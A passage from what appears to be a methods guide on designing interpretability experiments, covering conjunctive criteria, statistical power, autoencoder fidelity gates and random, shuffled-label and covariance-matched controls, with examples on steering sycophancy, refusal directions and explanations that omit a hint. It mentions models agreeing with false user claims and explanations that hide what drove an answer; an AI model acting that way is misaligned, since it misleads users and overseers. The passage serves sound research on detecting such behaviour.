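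Tests in a steering study are often positively correlated because they share data. Suppose a team compares the steered model with the unsteered model and with a model steered by a random direction. Both comparisons use the same steered answers. If the three sets of answers were equally noisy and otherwise independent, the correlation between the comparisons would be 0.5. The team can estimate the correlations from its discovery prompts and simulate the study a few thousand times to count how often every condition holds. This is safer than multiplying the separate powers, particularly when the conditions are of different kinds.

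### A size floor for the layer-14 example

In the invented example, the team's criterion could require both that the 95% interval around the rise in agreement excludes zero and that the estimated rise is at least 10 percentage points. The second condition is a magnitude floor, a minimum size for the estimate.

How often the two conditions hold depends on how many prompts change their answer when the team adds the direction. Suppose 30% do, or 120 of the 400. For a rise of exactly 10 points, 80 prompts have to switch to agreeing with the false statement and 40 have to switch away from it. Let *c* be the share of prompts that change, *d* the rise and *n* the number of prompts. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples of prompts, is then

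√((*c* − *d*²)/*n*) = √((0.30 − 0.01)/400) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 points. The 95% interval extends about 5.3 points on either side of the estimate, so any estimate of 10 or more automatically excludes zero. With 400 prompts, only the floor matters.

If the true effect is exactly 10 points, the estimate will exceed the 10-point floor only about half the time. The study therefore has about 50% power to detect the effect that the team called large enough, and more prompts will not change this. The minimum detectable effect, meaning the smallest true effect that the study would detect with 80% probability, is about 12.3 points with the floor and 7.6 without it. With 1,600 prompts and the floor, it would still be about 11.1 points. A team that expects an effect of 10 should therefore set its floor lower, perhaps at 7 or 8, if it can justify calling an effect of that size meaningful.

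The interval condition matters more in small studies. With fewer than about 110 prompts, an estimate of 10 points could have an interval that includes zero, and the floor alone would allow noise to count as a success. In a study of 4,000 prompts, the interval for a rise of 2 points would exclude zero, and only the floor would prevent the team from presenting it as a success. Which condition is harder to meet depends heavily on sample size, so it makes sense to include both and work out in advance which one will decide the result.

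Passing the floor doesn't establish that the true effect is at least 10 points. With 400 prompts, a true effect of 9 points would pass about 36% of the time. To show that the true effect exceeds 10 points, the team would have to make "the rise is 10 points or less" its null hypothesis, an approach that the FDA mentions for some vaccine trials. The whole confidence interval would then have to lie above 10, which requires an estimate of about 15 points. The true effect would have to be about 17 points for the test to have 80% power. Most interpretability plans with a floor seem to apply it only to the estimate, so they should not claim that the true effect reaches the floor.

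### A criterion with 108 conditions

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, required 108 conditions to hold at once. This single-author preprint, mentioned earlier for its rule against rescues, tested whether the format of a written theory affects how consistently language models turn it into a program. Two OpenAI models received five short psychological theories, either as ordinary sentences or as labelled instructions that stated what to hold fixed, what to change and which way the result should move. Each answer was a set of 11 equations, and a fixed program changed their inputs and recorded the resulting outputs. Panossian predicted that the labelled format would make the two models' equations behave more alike.

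The plan listed 27 criteria. The distance between the two models' programs for the same theory had to fall by at least 0.15, on a scale from −2 to 2, with a p-value of at most 0.05. Under the labelled format, a program had to be closer to its partner for the same theory than to programs for other theories in at least 80% of comparisons. The benefit also had to appear for each of the five theories and for each of four combinations of wording. All 27 criteria had to hold on both the raw values and their ranks, for changes to one input and for changes to two inputs together, so 108 conditions (27 × 2 × 2) had to be met.

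Nineteen passed and 89 failed. The models' programs for the same theory could be matched no better than chance, with scores between 47% and 52% against the required 80%. The one measure that moved was the distance for changes to two inputs. It fell by 0.517 on raw values (p = 0.0013) but by only 0.069 on ranks (p = 0.028), below the required minimum of 0.15.

The verdict of "not supported" means that the prediction failed as a whole, because the labelled format did not produce a consistent benefit across theories, wordings and measures. It gives little indication of how badly the prediction failed, since the verdict would have been the same if 107 conditions had passed. The count of 89 is also a poor measure of this because many of the criteria overlap. For example, an average near zero will usually fail both its floor and its p-value criterion. The individual estimates, all of which Panossian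 publishes with exact p-values, are more useful. They show a clear failure on most measures and an unresolved result on one.

The verdict also can't show that format has no effect. The models wrote 320 programs, but Panossian randomised the format in only 16 blocks, so the tests have 16 independent units. If the effects in all the blocks were equal in size, at least 12 would have to point the right way to reach the 5% level. Panossian writes that no result with 11 could reach it, but that is true only for effects of equal size. The study's own rank result had 11 positive blocks and a p-value of 0.028. The plan included no case with a known effect, so nobody knows whether the setup could have detected a benefit of the required size.

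Raw values and ranks may disagree partly because of the criterion itself. Converting values to ranks limits how far apart two distances can be relative to their sum, so the same underlying difference may give a smaller score. A floor of 0.15 would then be harder to reach on ranks than on raw values. Alternatively, a few blocks with unusually large values may have exaggerated the raw result. Panossian describes both explanations but cannot choose between them, having noticed the problem with the floor only after seeing the results. Researchers who plan to apply one floor to two scales should check on simulated data that both can reach it.

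### Majority rules, weighted scores and ordered tests

Researchers who find a conjunctive criterion too strict have several alternatives, but passing each one supports a different claim. The table compares them for three independent tests at the 5% level. The third column describes a study in which two effects are strong and the third is absent.

| Rule | Passes if all three effects are absent | Passes if one of the three is absent | Passes if all are real, each with 80% power |
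|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.01% | 5% | 51% |
| At least two | 0.7% | nearly always | 90% |
| Equally weighted total | 5% | nearly always | over 99% |
| Any one | 14% | nearly always | 99% |

A majority rule can support the claim that at least two of the three effects are real, but testing each effect at the ordinary 5% level is too lenient even for that claim. If one effect is strong and the other two are absent, the rule is met whenever either absent effect passes by chance, which happens 9.75% of the time. Testing each effect at 2.5% lowers this rate to below 5%. A majority rule makes sense when the tests are interchangeable, such as when a team tests the same question on five similar models. It makes less sense when one of the three tests is the comparison with a random direction, because the team could succeed without passing that comparison.

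Some medical criteria resemble majority rules but apply to each patient rather than to the results of separate tests. A standard measure for rheumatoid arthritis counts a patient as improved if they progress on two specific aspects of the disease and on at least three of five others. The trial then runs a single test on the share of patients who improved. A steering team could similarly count a prompt as a success only if the model agrees with the false statement and gives a coherent answer. This avoids a second test, but the FDA warns that such measures can lose power if the components don't tend to improve together in the same patient.

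A weighted score adds results together, so a strong result on one measure can offset a weak one on another. Three tests with standardised scores of 5.0, 0.5 and 0.2 give a combined score of 5.7/√3, or 3.3, which is highly significant even though two of the three effects may not exist. Drug trials face a similar problem when they combine several events into one outcome. In a kidney trial that the FDA describes, the combined outcome was kidney failure, death or a doubling of a blood marker of kidney damage. The blood marker accounted for 52% of first events and deaths for 29%. A drug could improve such an outcome mainly through its least serious component, or even while making a more serious one worse. A weighted score is suitable if the claim is about an overall average, but the plan also has to fix the weights.

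Ordered testing is often the best alternative. The team lists its tests in a fixed order, runs each at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. It can claim only the results before that failure. Whatever the order, the team makes a false claim only if the first test of an absent effect succeeds by chance, so the overall error rate stays at or below 5%. All three tests still succeed only 51% of the time, but a team that fails the third can keep the first two results.

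The tests have to be in the right order, however. In the FDA's example, the first test has a p-value of 0.59 and the second a p-value of 0.001. Because the first test fails, the second cannot count as significant, although a Bonferroni correction would have accepted it. Ordered testing therefore works best when each claim depends on the one before. A team studying a steering direction might test whether it changes the model's answers, then whether it does so more than a random direction, and then whether the effect extends to new topics.

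### Which conditions belong in the list

A condition belongs in a conjunctive criterion if the claim would be false without it. To check, the team can suppose that only this condition fails and ask whether the claim would still be true. A strong fabric that catches fire easily is not acceptable upholstery, so the flammability test belongs in Berger's list.

The invented team claims that its direction at layer 14 raises agreement with false statements. If the interval includes zero, the team has not shown a rise. If a random direction of the same size has the same effect, the claim about this particular direction is wrong. Both conditions therefore belong in the success criteria. The magnitude floor also belongs there if readers will take the claim to mean that the effect is large enough to matter. If the team wants to call the result "a sycophancy direction", it needs another condition, because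 a direction that makes the model say "yes" regardless of the user's view would pass all of these. The team could require the steered model to say "no" more often when a user wrongly rejects a true statement.

A high probe score at layer 14 does not belong in the success criteria, because the claim is about steering. Success in a second model belongs only if the claim covers more than one model. Repeating the analysis with another grader or another way of calculating the interval is a useful check, but the team can report it as a secondary result.

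Requiring an effect to appear in every subgroup makes a study especially likely to miss a real effect. Suppose the 400 prompts cover eight topics, with 50 prompts each, and the true rise is 12 points in every topic. Each topic's estimate has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so it will be positive about 94% of the time, but all eight will be positive only about 63% of the time. The criterion would therefore reject a uniform effect in more than a third of studies. Panossian's requirements for all five theories and all four wordings carry the same risk. They are justified only because the claim was explicitly about a uniform benefit, and testing that claim fairly would take much more data.

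Two of Panossian's 27 criteria tested the measurement rather than the claim, by checking whether the procedure for matching programs had produced usable matches. Both failed in all four versions of the analysis. Panossian treats this as a limitation that affects the positive result as much as the null ones. Checks like these are more useful if a study has to pass them before anyone reads the main result, because failing them makes the other criteria hard to interpret.

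The plan also required each stage to pass 13 validity checks, one of which was that every run finish on its first attempt. Three runs in the two-input stage timed out while checking stored timestamp files, before reading any data, and Panossian repeated them. Under a strict reading of the plan, these timeouts made the whole stage invalid. Panossian argues that the check concerned the history of the run, not the quality of the data, and reports the stage as valid but not supported. That is probably the sensible reading, but Panossian had to make an exception to the plan after the fact because of a condition that had no bearing on whether the claim was true.

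## Fidelity gates that check the instrument before the test

Panossian counted two checks on the matching procedure among the criteria for success. A fidelity gate is instead a separate pass-or-fail check that researchers make before they read the result of the primary test. It checks whether the measuring tool represents the model well enough for that result to be meaningful. The quantity the gate must measure depends on the tool.

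### Reconstruction error and changes in the output

A claim about a sparse autoencoder's features is only as good as the activations that the autoencoder rebuilds from them. The usual measure of the mismatch with the real activations is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / E‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

Here *x* is the activation, *x̂* the reconstruction, *x̄* the average activation, and E an average over many tokens. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the autoencoder does no better than replacing every activation with the average.

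A low FVU can hide large errors. In many language models, a few tokens have activations so large that most of the variance lies along one direction, which an autoencoder easily learns to reconstruct. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that if this direction holds a share *w* of the variance, the FVU for everything else is about 1/(1 − *w*) times the reported FVU. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The two FVUs are nearly equal for several published dictionaries, but the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the reported one for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 times for Qwen Scope. Qwen Scope's ratio fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan filtered out the extreme activations, as its developers had done in training.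 A plan with an FVU gate should therefore use the error outside the dominant direction, or at least state which activations it excludes.

A gate can also measure how the reconstruction affects the model's output. Researchers run the model once unaltered and once with the reconstruction in place of the real activations. If *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the two runs give to the next token *v*, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

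D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)),

summed over the vocabulary and measured in nats. It is zero if the outputs are identical. Suppose the unaltered model gives "is" a probability of 70% and "are" 30%, and the reconstruction changes this to 60% and 40%. The divergence is then 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022 nats.

Some benchmarks rescale this number. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses 1 − D(*p*‖*q*)/D(*p*‖*p*₀), where *p*₀ is the output after setting the activations to zero. Rescaling makes models easier to compare, but zeroing a layer usually damages the output so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. If zeroing gives a divergence of 10 nats, a reconstruction with a divergence of 0.5 nats scores 0.95, although 0.5 nats is more than 20 times the divergence in the example above.

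The two kinds of measure can give conflicting results. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) notes that autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output tend to have high reconstruction error but low KL divergence. Such an autoencoder could pass a gate for a claim about behaviour but fail one for a claim about the geometry of the activations.

The model's prediction loss, which measures how well it predicts the correct token, is a poor substitute for either. In the vision models studied in *Prisma* (2025), some reconstructions lowered the loss, so a gate that rejected only increases in loss would have missed the change. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder whose KL divergence was more than four times that of a standard one, although the language model's predictions improved. It treats the high divergence as a harmless result of sharper predictions. That is reasonable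 if the aim is better predictions, but a study of why a model makes mistakes needs a reconstruction that preserves them.

Good average reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the feature being tested is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined 17 features that pointed in the expected direction but had no causal effect, and found that none had activated on the relevant inputs, so removing them couldn't change anything. The paper recommends reporting, alongside every causal result, the share of relevant inputs on which the feature activates, so that readers can tell a weak effect from an inactive feature.

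### Task competence and the Strength Controls study

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put several gates before their experiments in the preprint *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. Different methods can rebuild the same activation from the same dictionary using different amounts of each feature, so patches that copy those features from one sentence to another will also differ. The researchers asked whether such patches have the same effect once they are equally strong. They mostly used sentence openings in which a second noun separates the subject from the verb and the model has to choose between "is" and "are". They tested whether copying features from a plural sentence into a singular one made the model switch to the plural verb, and the reverse.

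Before measuring the effects of the alternative patches, the researchers checked each pair of sentences. The unaltered model had to choose the right verb in both, since a model that cannot do a task has no mechanism for that task that researchers could patch. After reconstruction, the model's top choice had to stay the same, and the KL divergence could not exceed 0.02 nats in either sentence.

One candidate was a pair of features from a public source for the model Gemma-2-2B. The model could do the task, choosing the right verb on 125 of 128 inputs. But none of the inputs met the KL cap, which left 0 of 64 pairs eligible, so the team stopped without testing whether the two features affect verb agreement. It describes the outcome as a failure of reconstruction, not as evidence against the features. Without the gate, the team might have patched the features, found a weak effect, and had no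 way to tell whether the features were unimportant or the dictionary had misrepresented the model on these sentences.

A patch must also be able to transfer the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing all of the recipient's activations at the patched positions with those from the donor sentence, then repeating the swap with only the part that the autoencoder could reconstruct. When they extended the study to "himself" and "herself", each swap had to change the model's answer on at least half of the eligible inputs. If the full swap fails, the relevant information is probably elsewhere in the network; if only the reconstructed version fails, the autoencoder has lost that information. The team tried six times to find further grammatical tasks, but no attempt reached the main question. Two failed at the full swap, two failed at the reconstruction check, and two stopped because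 no small group of features worked.

The comparisons that passed show that the plan needs to define "equally strong". On 304 new inputs for a Llama model, the reference patch changed the model's preferred verb 175 times. An alternative patch scaled to the same overall size missed 11 of these changes and added one that the reference patch did not make. Scaled instead to match the reference patch's KL divergence, it reproduced all 175 and added none. On only 24 inputs for "himself" and "herself", however, matching the size at each token came closer to the reference than matching the divergence.

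Patches can also change behaviour by pushing the model into states that it never reaches on ordinary text. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, checks for this by fitting a normal distribution to each component's ordinary activations. By default, it flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the centre exceeds 2. This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations, but it tends to grow with the number of dimensions. In a normal distribution with 4,096 dimensions, ordinary points lie about 64 from the centre. Researchers should therefore check how many unpatched activations the default threshold flags before using it as a gate.

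### Instruments that return plausible numbers

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurements that were wrong but looked like findings. The single-author preprint draws on one research programme about how models decide to refuse harmful requests. Each failure appeared in only one or two of the four models studied.

One failure involved attribution. An attribution divides the movement of the model's running sum along a chosen direction, such as one linked to refusal, among the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that add to it. The contributions should add up to the movement that actually occurred, so a gate can check the ratio

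(sum of the attributed contributions) / (actual movement along the direction),

which should be 1. For OLMo-3-7B it was 3.05. The original gate required at least 0.90 and therefore passed an attribution that was three times too large. OLMo-3 rescales each block's output before adding it to the running sum, and the calculation had used the outputs before rescaling. Once Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this, the ratio was 0.9999. The feed-forward blocks' share of the total rose from 0.23 to 0.384, so the error had distorted the relative contributions as well as their sum.

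The revised gate accepts only ratios from 0.90 to 1.10, because any quantity with a correct value needs limits on both sides. Even a ratio of 1 doesn't rule out errors that cancel, such as when one head gets too much credit and another gets too little.

Another failure concerned a projection score, which measures how much of a direction lies within the space spanned by a few others, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Reblitz-Richardson used it to test whether OLMo-3's refusal direction overlaps with three directions that represent moral content and, as a positive control, scored each moral direction against the other two, which should give a high result. At the token just before the model's answer, the moral directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557 set from random directions. A low score for the refusal direction at this position would therefore not have been good evidence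 that refusal is unrelated to morality, because the moral directions themselves scored low.

The cause was the narrow range of activations at that token. The participation ratio (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the main axes of the activations, estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. Here it was 14.7, although the activations have thousands of dimensions. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a random direction has a typical projection of √(3/14.7), or about 0.45, onto any three-dimensional subspace. The moral directions seem to have scored about the same as typical random ones, which is enough to make the test useless at that position. Reblitz-Richardson says that they scored below random ones, but 0.557 is the random directions' 95th percentile, not their typical score.

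Two of the failures came from outcomes that were already at or near their limits. In Llama-3.1-8B, a patch that swapped the content of requests changed the refusal measure erratically, which made the patch look faulty. But it shifted the model's moral judgements consistently, so the patch worked. The refusal measure had little room to change because the model already refused 83% to 100% of these requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, text that excused a harmful request reversed 0 of 7 refusals, and the bootstrap interval around the resulting score had a width of zero. But with only seven cases, the true rate could have been as high as about 43%. A later test with stronger text reversed 6 of 10 refusals.

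A measurement can also come too late in the network. At layer 16 of Llama, adding harmful content to a request appeared to affect refusal far more than removing it did, with an asymmetry score of +0.82. At layer 12 the score was −0.28, with an interval that included zero. The model's answer was already fixed by layer 16. A team that names a confirmatory layer should therefore use its discovery data to check that the behaviour can still change there.

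### How gates go wrong

The simplest way to defeat a gate is to loosen it after it fails. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which does not study model internals, reports a case of this. In the study, 39 of 42 gating scenarios met their target, and the study then reclassified the other three and added a new screen. The change may have been sensible, but readers can judge it only because the paper gives the original count.

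Other teams have held to their gates after near misses. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), which also does not study model internals, skipped its main data collection for one system because it scored 0.0128 in the pilot, just below the threshold of 0.013. Zhang and colleagues dropped a planned test of how often patches change the answer because the eligible pairs would have given a margin of error of 0.1053, above the plan's limit of 0.10. They later used the same pairs for a different question, which they specified before looking at the effects.

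Switching the metric loosens a gate just as effectively. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), which tested whether language models give stable ratings, one gate failed, but two other measures of agreement would have given 95% and 98.6%. The plan had ruled out substituting either one. A team that wants to be able to repair its instrument can list the permitted repairs in advance. *From Plato to Aristotle* allowed at most four listed estimators for one of its tests. It reports that all of the candidates failed the preliminary check, and the test did not go ahead.

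A gate can also bias the result if the outcome affects which cases it excludes. Steering at high strength often produces gibberish, so researchers reasonably check that the answers remain coherent. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applied this check to each intervention as a whole, and interpreted the effect only if the model still answered "True" or "False". Dropping individual prompts is riskier. Suppose that in the invented example the steered model produces gibberish on 100 of the 400 prompts, all ones where it used to correct the user, and answers the other 300 as before. No prompt has switched to agreement, but if the team drops the incoherent answers, 120 of the remaining 300 agree, or 40%, compared with 30% before. The study then meets its 10-point floor even though steering only made some answers incoherent. The team's plan avoids this by counting a vague answer as not agreeing.

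Even gates that don't depend on the outcome change which cases the result covers. Zhang and colleagues began their largest comparison with 1,984 sentence pairs. Only 337 passed the checks on competence and reconstruction, and 252 remained after the checks on the alternative methods. The result applies to sentences that the model gets right and the autoencoder reconstructs well, which may be easier than the rest.

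A later step of the same study shows how large the difference can be. The team could match the strength of the alternative patch on 478 of 504 inputs. The 26 inputs that dropped out had a larger average gap between the two patches' effects before matching, 1.975 compared with 0.752 for the other 478. After matching, the average gap was 0.028 on the 478 inputs, or 0.076 on all 504 when the best attempt for each failure is included. Zhang and colleagues report both figures, and they required at least 80% of the inputs in each grammatical category to remain.

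A gate can report success even when some of its checks haven't run. *Silent Success* (Dong Hyeon Jeon, 2026) describes a software release gate that printed PASS for about two weeks although one part had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of eight. The gate counted violations only among checks that had produced a result, so a crashed check could not make it fail. An interpretability gate can fail in the same way. If a script fails the gate only when an eligible pair exceeds the KL cap, the gate passes when no pair is eligible.

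Jeon repaired the gate by adding a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks the release, and by comparing the number of completed checks with the number expected. The article also recommends testing every gate on an input in which all cases fail. A gate can become outdated too. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), on the side effects of removing a model's refusals, first evaluated a gate on data that included a faulty run, then collected clean data and checked the gate again. The gate still passed.

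Sometimes a faulty gate rejects a sound instrument. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of a study on models that simulate an environment, more of the investigated gate failures came from defects in the gates than from defects in the runs. Reblitz-Richardson's check for narrow positions would have rejected GPT-OSS's decision token, although the moral directions there scored above the random threshold (0.53 against 0.48). Reblitz-Richardson therefore uses the positive control to accept or reject a position and treats the participation ratio as a warning.

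Passing a gate is not evidence for the claim, because a faithful autoencoder is equally compatible with a feature that controls the model's behaviour and one that does nothing. *Position* (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that five used a validation metric to support a causal claim, while only two clearly kept the two apart. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, so it cannot show how common the mistake is.

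### Setting a threshold from pilot data

The right cap varies between studies because the acceptable error depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the invented team takes its layer-14 direction from a sparse autoencoder and runs every prompt through the reconstruction. On its 200 discovery prompts, the team can substitute the reconstruction without steering and count how often the answer changes between agreeing and not agreeing. If this happens on 2% of prompts with a divergence below 0.05 nats and on 12% of those above, a cap of 0.05 keeps the disturbance small compared with a 10-point effect. The team should choose the cap from these unsteered runs, because trying several caps and keeping the one with the largest steering effect would bias the gate toward the claim.

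The cap also has to be above the instrument's noise. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, the pilot repeated each measurement, and the gate used the largest difference between any two repeats. The invented team could run the unaltered model several times with the real experiment's settings, because a cap below the divergence between those runs would reject a perfect reconstruction. For a ratio such as the attribution total, the pilot should set both an upper and a lower limit.

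The team can also use the pilot to work out how many prompts it has to write. If 60% of the discovery prompts pass, it needs about 670 new ones to keep 400. It would need about 2,350 if the pass rate were 17%, as it was for the first checks in the largest comparison by Zhang and colleagues. If the team ignores this, it may have too little data left for the primary test even if the gate works.

To plan their new Llama inputs, Zhang and colleagues used an earlier set only to estimate how much the results vary. They increased that estimate by half as a precaution and calculated that they needed the equivalent of 64 independent groups of sentences. They wrote 512 pairs in 256 groups. After all the checks, 152 pairs (304 inputs) remained, equivalent to about 98 independent groups, and the test met its precision target.

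Before freezing the gate, the team should try it on a deliberately broken instrument, such as an autoencoder with a shuffled dictionary. If the instrument still passes, the cap is too loose or the check is not running. The plan then records the cap, the minimum number of eligible prompts in each topic and the permitted repairs, and the team applies the gate unchanged to the new prompts.

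## Negative and positive controls

An instrument that passes its fidelity gate can still measure an effect unrelated to the claim. If the invented team's model agrees with more false statements after steering, the cause may be the sycophancy direction specifically, or it may be that adding any vector of that size at layer 14 makes the model more agreeable. A negative control is a comparison in which the claimed effect should be absent, such as steering in a random direction. A positive control is a case in which the effect is known to be present or has been planted, so the test should find it.

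### What each negative control rules out

A negative control keeps part of the real experiment and removes the rest, so it can rule out only explanations that depend on the part it keeps.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal size | The layer, the token positions and the size of the push | Everything learned from the prompts | Any push of this size has the effect |
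| Random direction in the main activation subspace | Also the axes along which activations vary most | The link to the concept | Any push along these axes has the effect |
| Direction built from shuffled labels | The same prompts and the same formula | The link between prompts and labels | The procedure gives such a direction whatever the labels |
| Untrained network | The architecture, the inputs and the analysis | Everything the model learned | The score comes from the inputs or the architecture |

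A random direction is the easiest control to make. Researchers draw one random number per dimension and scale the result to the length of the real vector. In a space of *d* dimensions, the cosine between the random direction and the real one typically differs from zero by about 1/√*d*, or 0.014 for 5,000 dimensions. The two are therefore nearly at right angles, and the random vector has almost no component along the real one. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used this control in a single run, found no clear change in how often the model declined to answer, and concluded that its real direction was responsible for the effect.

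One run with a random direction is a weak control, because random directions can also change a model's behavior. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths, although the real direction shifted it far more. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested 50 random directions at each of three layers for a consistent steering effect, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them passed. None of them brought out the model's assistant persona, though some of the real features did. Passing the test was therefore poor evidence that a feature was meaningful, but the control did not undermine the narrower claim that some features bring out the persona.

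The number of random directions also limits how small the p-value can be. The formula is the same as in the shuffling test for layers, so with 20 directions the p-value cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) used 100 directions, and several effects far outside the range of the controls all have a p-value of 0.010, the lowest possible with that number.

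Two directions of equal length can disturb a model's output by very different amounts. For a small push of strength *c* along a direction *v*, the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered outputs is roughly ½*c*²(*v*ᵀ*Fv*), where the Fisher information matrix *F* describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. If *v*ᵀ*Fv* is four times as large for one direction as for another, the first needs only half the strength to cause the same disturbance. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore set a separate strength for each direction, without using the behaviour scores, so that the average divergence on unrelated prompts lay between 0.09 and 0.11.

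A random direction also lies mostly outside the few axes along which activations vary most, so pushing activations along it may have little effect on the model. The subspace control uses directions drawn from those axes instead. Luo and colleagues used the top eight.

A shuffled-label control repeats every step of building the direction, but with random labels. In each of the invented team's 100 prompt pairs, one answer endorses the false belief and the other corrects it. In the control, a coin flip decides which answer in each pair is labeled the endorsement. If the resulting direction steers the model as well as the original, the team can't attribute the effect to the difference between endorsing and correcting.

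Untrained networks are useful controls for probes and similarity scores, but not for steering experiments like the invented one, because a network with random weights gives no meaningful answers to steer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a preprint, fitted linear maps that predict one model's activations from another's. For language models, the maps explained a median of 82% of the variance, compared with 19% when the target network was untrained. For protein models, the figures were 47% and 39%, so the 47% fit is weak evidence that the two models had learned anything in common. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used a milder version of this control, a smaller model that was trained but had never generated the responses in question.

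### Naming the control that decides the verdict

A result can look strong against one control and weak against another. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) measured how cleanly activations separate the classes in three data sets. Shuffling the labels reduced this measure to about zero on all three, even the hardest, where it had been only 0.02. Pushing the activations along the real direction reduced accuracy 10.8 times as much as pushing them along random directions on the easiest data set, but only 1.3 times as much on the hardest. Even the 1.3 overstates the real direction's advantage, because it compares that direction's largest drop with the average drop for 20 random ones.

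*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a case in which the choice of control changes the conclusion. It studies language models that explain an answer they have already given. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this hint raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations seldom mentioned the hint. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation still depends on the hint.

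To test this, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that encodes which option the hint named and erased it from the activations at the end of the question. Eftekharizadeh then measured how far the erasure moved the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation towards what it would have been if the hint had named another option. Changing the hint itself scores 1 on this scale.

In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the direction had a tiny effect of 0.0028 (95% interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), though this was the largest in the study. Eftekharizadeh compared it with a covariance-matched control, a random direction drawn to follow the activations' usual pattern of variation. The control's average effect was −0.0007, and the real direction's effect was clearly larger in all three runs. However, directions fitted to shuffled option labels had effects of 0.0017 to 0.0022, or 61% to 76% of the real direction's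 effect. A paper that used only the covariance-matched control could have reported that the explanation uses the hint.

Whether a result passes a control also depends on the exact comparison. The real direction's effect was significantly larger than that of the shuffled directions in two of the three runs, so the result would have passed in those runs if the rule had required only a significant difference. Eftekharizadeh's plan was stricter and required the upper confidence limit on the control's share of the effect to be below 50%. Against the shuffled labels, the result failed this rule in every run. Eftekharizadeh writes that a geometry-matched control alone would not have rejected the result. That is true if the test is whether the real direction has a larger effect than the control, but under the plan's 50% rule, the result passed against the covariance-matched control in only one of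 the three runs.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the whole criterion in a variant of the experiment that replaced the component along the direction instead of erasing it. Every direction had length one, but Eftekharizadeh found that replacement along the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as the shuffled-label control and about twelve times as much as the covariance-matched one. The preprint reports both the pass and the imbalance, without adjusting either. A future plan could prevent this imbalance by matching how much the real and control replacements change the activations.

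Activation patching needs a control of the same kind. When Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the answering run into the explanation run, the output moved by 0.194 if the copied run contained the original hint and by 0.189 if it contained a different one. Almost all of this movement came from inserting activations at mismatched positions, and the difference between the two hints was indistinguishable from zero after a correction. Without the different-hint control, the hint's effect would have been reported as 0.194.

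A plan has to name the deciding control, the statistic and the margin. The best control tests the most plausible rival explanation. If the rival is that any strong perturbation makes the model agreeable, random directions are enough. If the claim is that the direction represents sycophancy and not just something common to the training pairs, the deciding control should be a direction computed from the same pairs with shuffled labels. A team can also require its result to beat several controls, but each then becomes a condition in a conjunctive criterion, which reduces statistical power.

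### The SteerCheck verdict

In their preprint, Luo and colleagues chose the demanding version. They tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, which they built from paired answers much like the invented team's and added at layer 28. On 128 test items, they measured in logits how far steering moved the model's preference towards the non-sycophantic of two answers. They compared the vector with 320 directions from each of three families: random directions, directions in the main subspace, and sign-randomized directions, their version of shuffled labels.

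The vector had to beat each of the three families on both the mean effect and the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects. The second statistic is a tail condition that shows whether steering backfires on some items. All six tests had to reach a p-value below 0.01 after Holm's correction across the three families.

The mean effect was 4.23. The table compares this effect with those of the three families and shows how closely each family's directions resembled the tested vector.

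| Family | 95th percentile of mean effects | Draws at or above 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.58 | 25.3% |

The vector's mean effect passed the comparison with random and subspace directions but not with sign-randomized ones. The tail condition failed against all three families, with adjusted p-values from 0.79 to 0.97. The seventh-lowest effect was −1.5, so steering moved the model towards sycophancy by at least 1.5 logits on at least seven items. In every family, at least a quarter of the directions did no worse on this measure. The vector therefore did not pass overall, although it clearly had an effect, since reversing it changed the score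 by −3.90.

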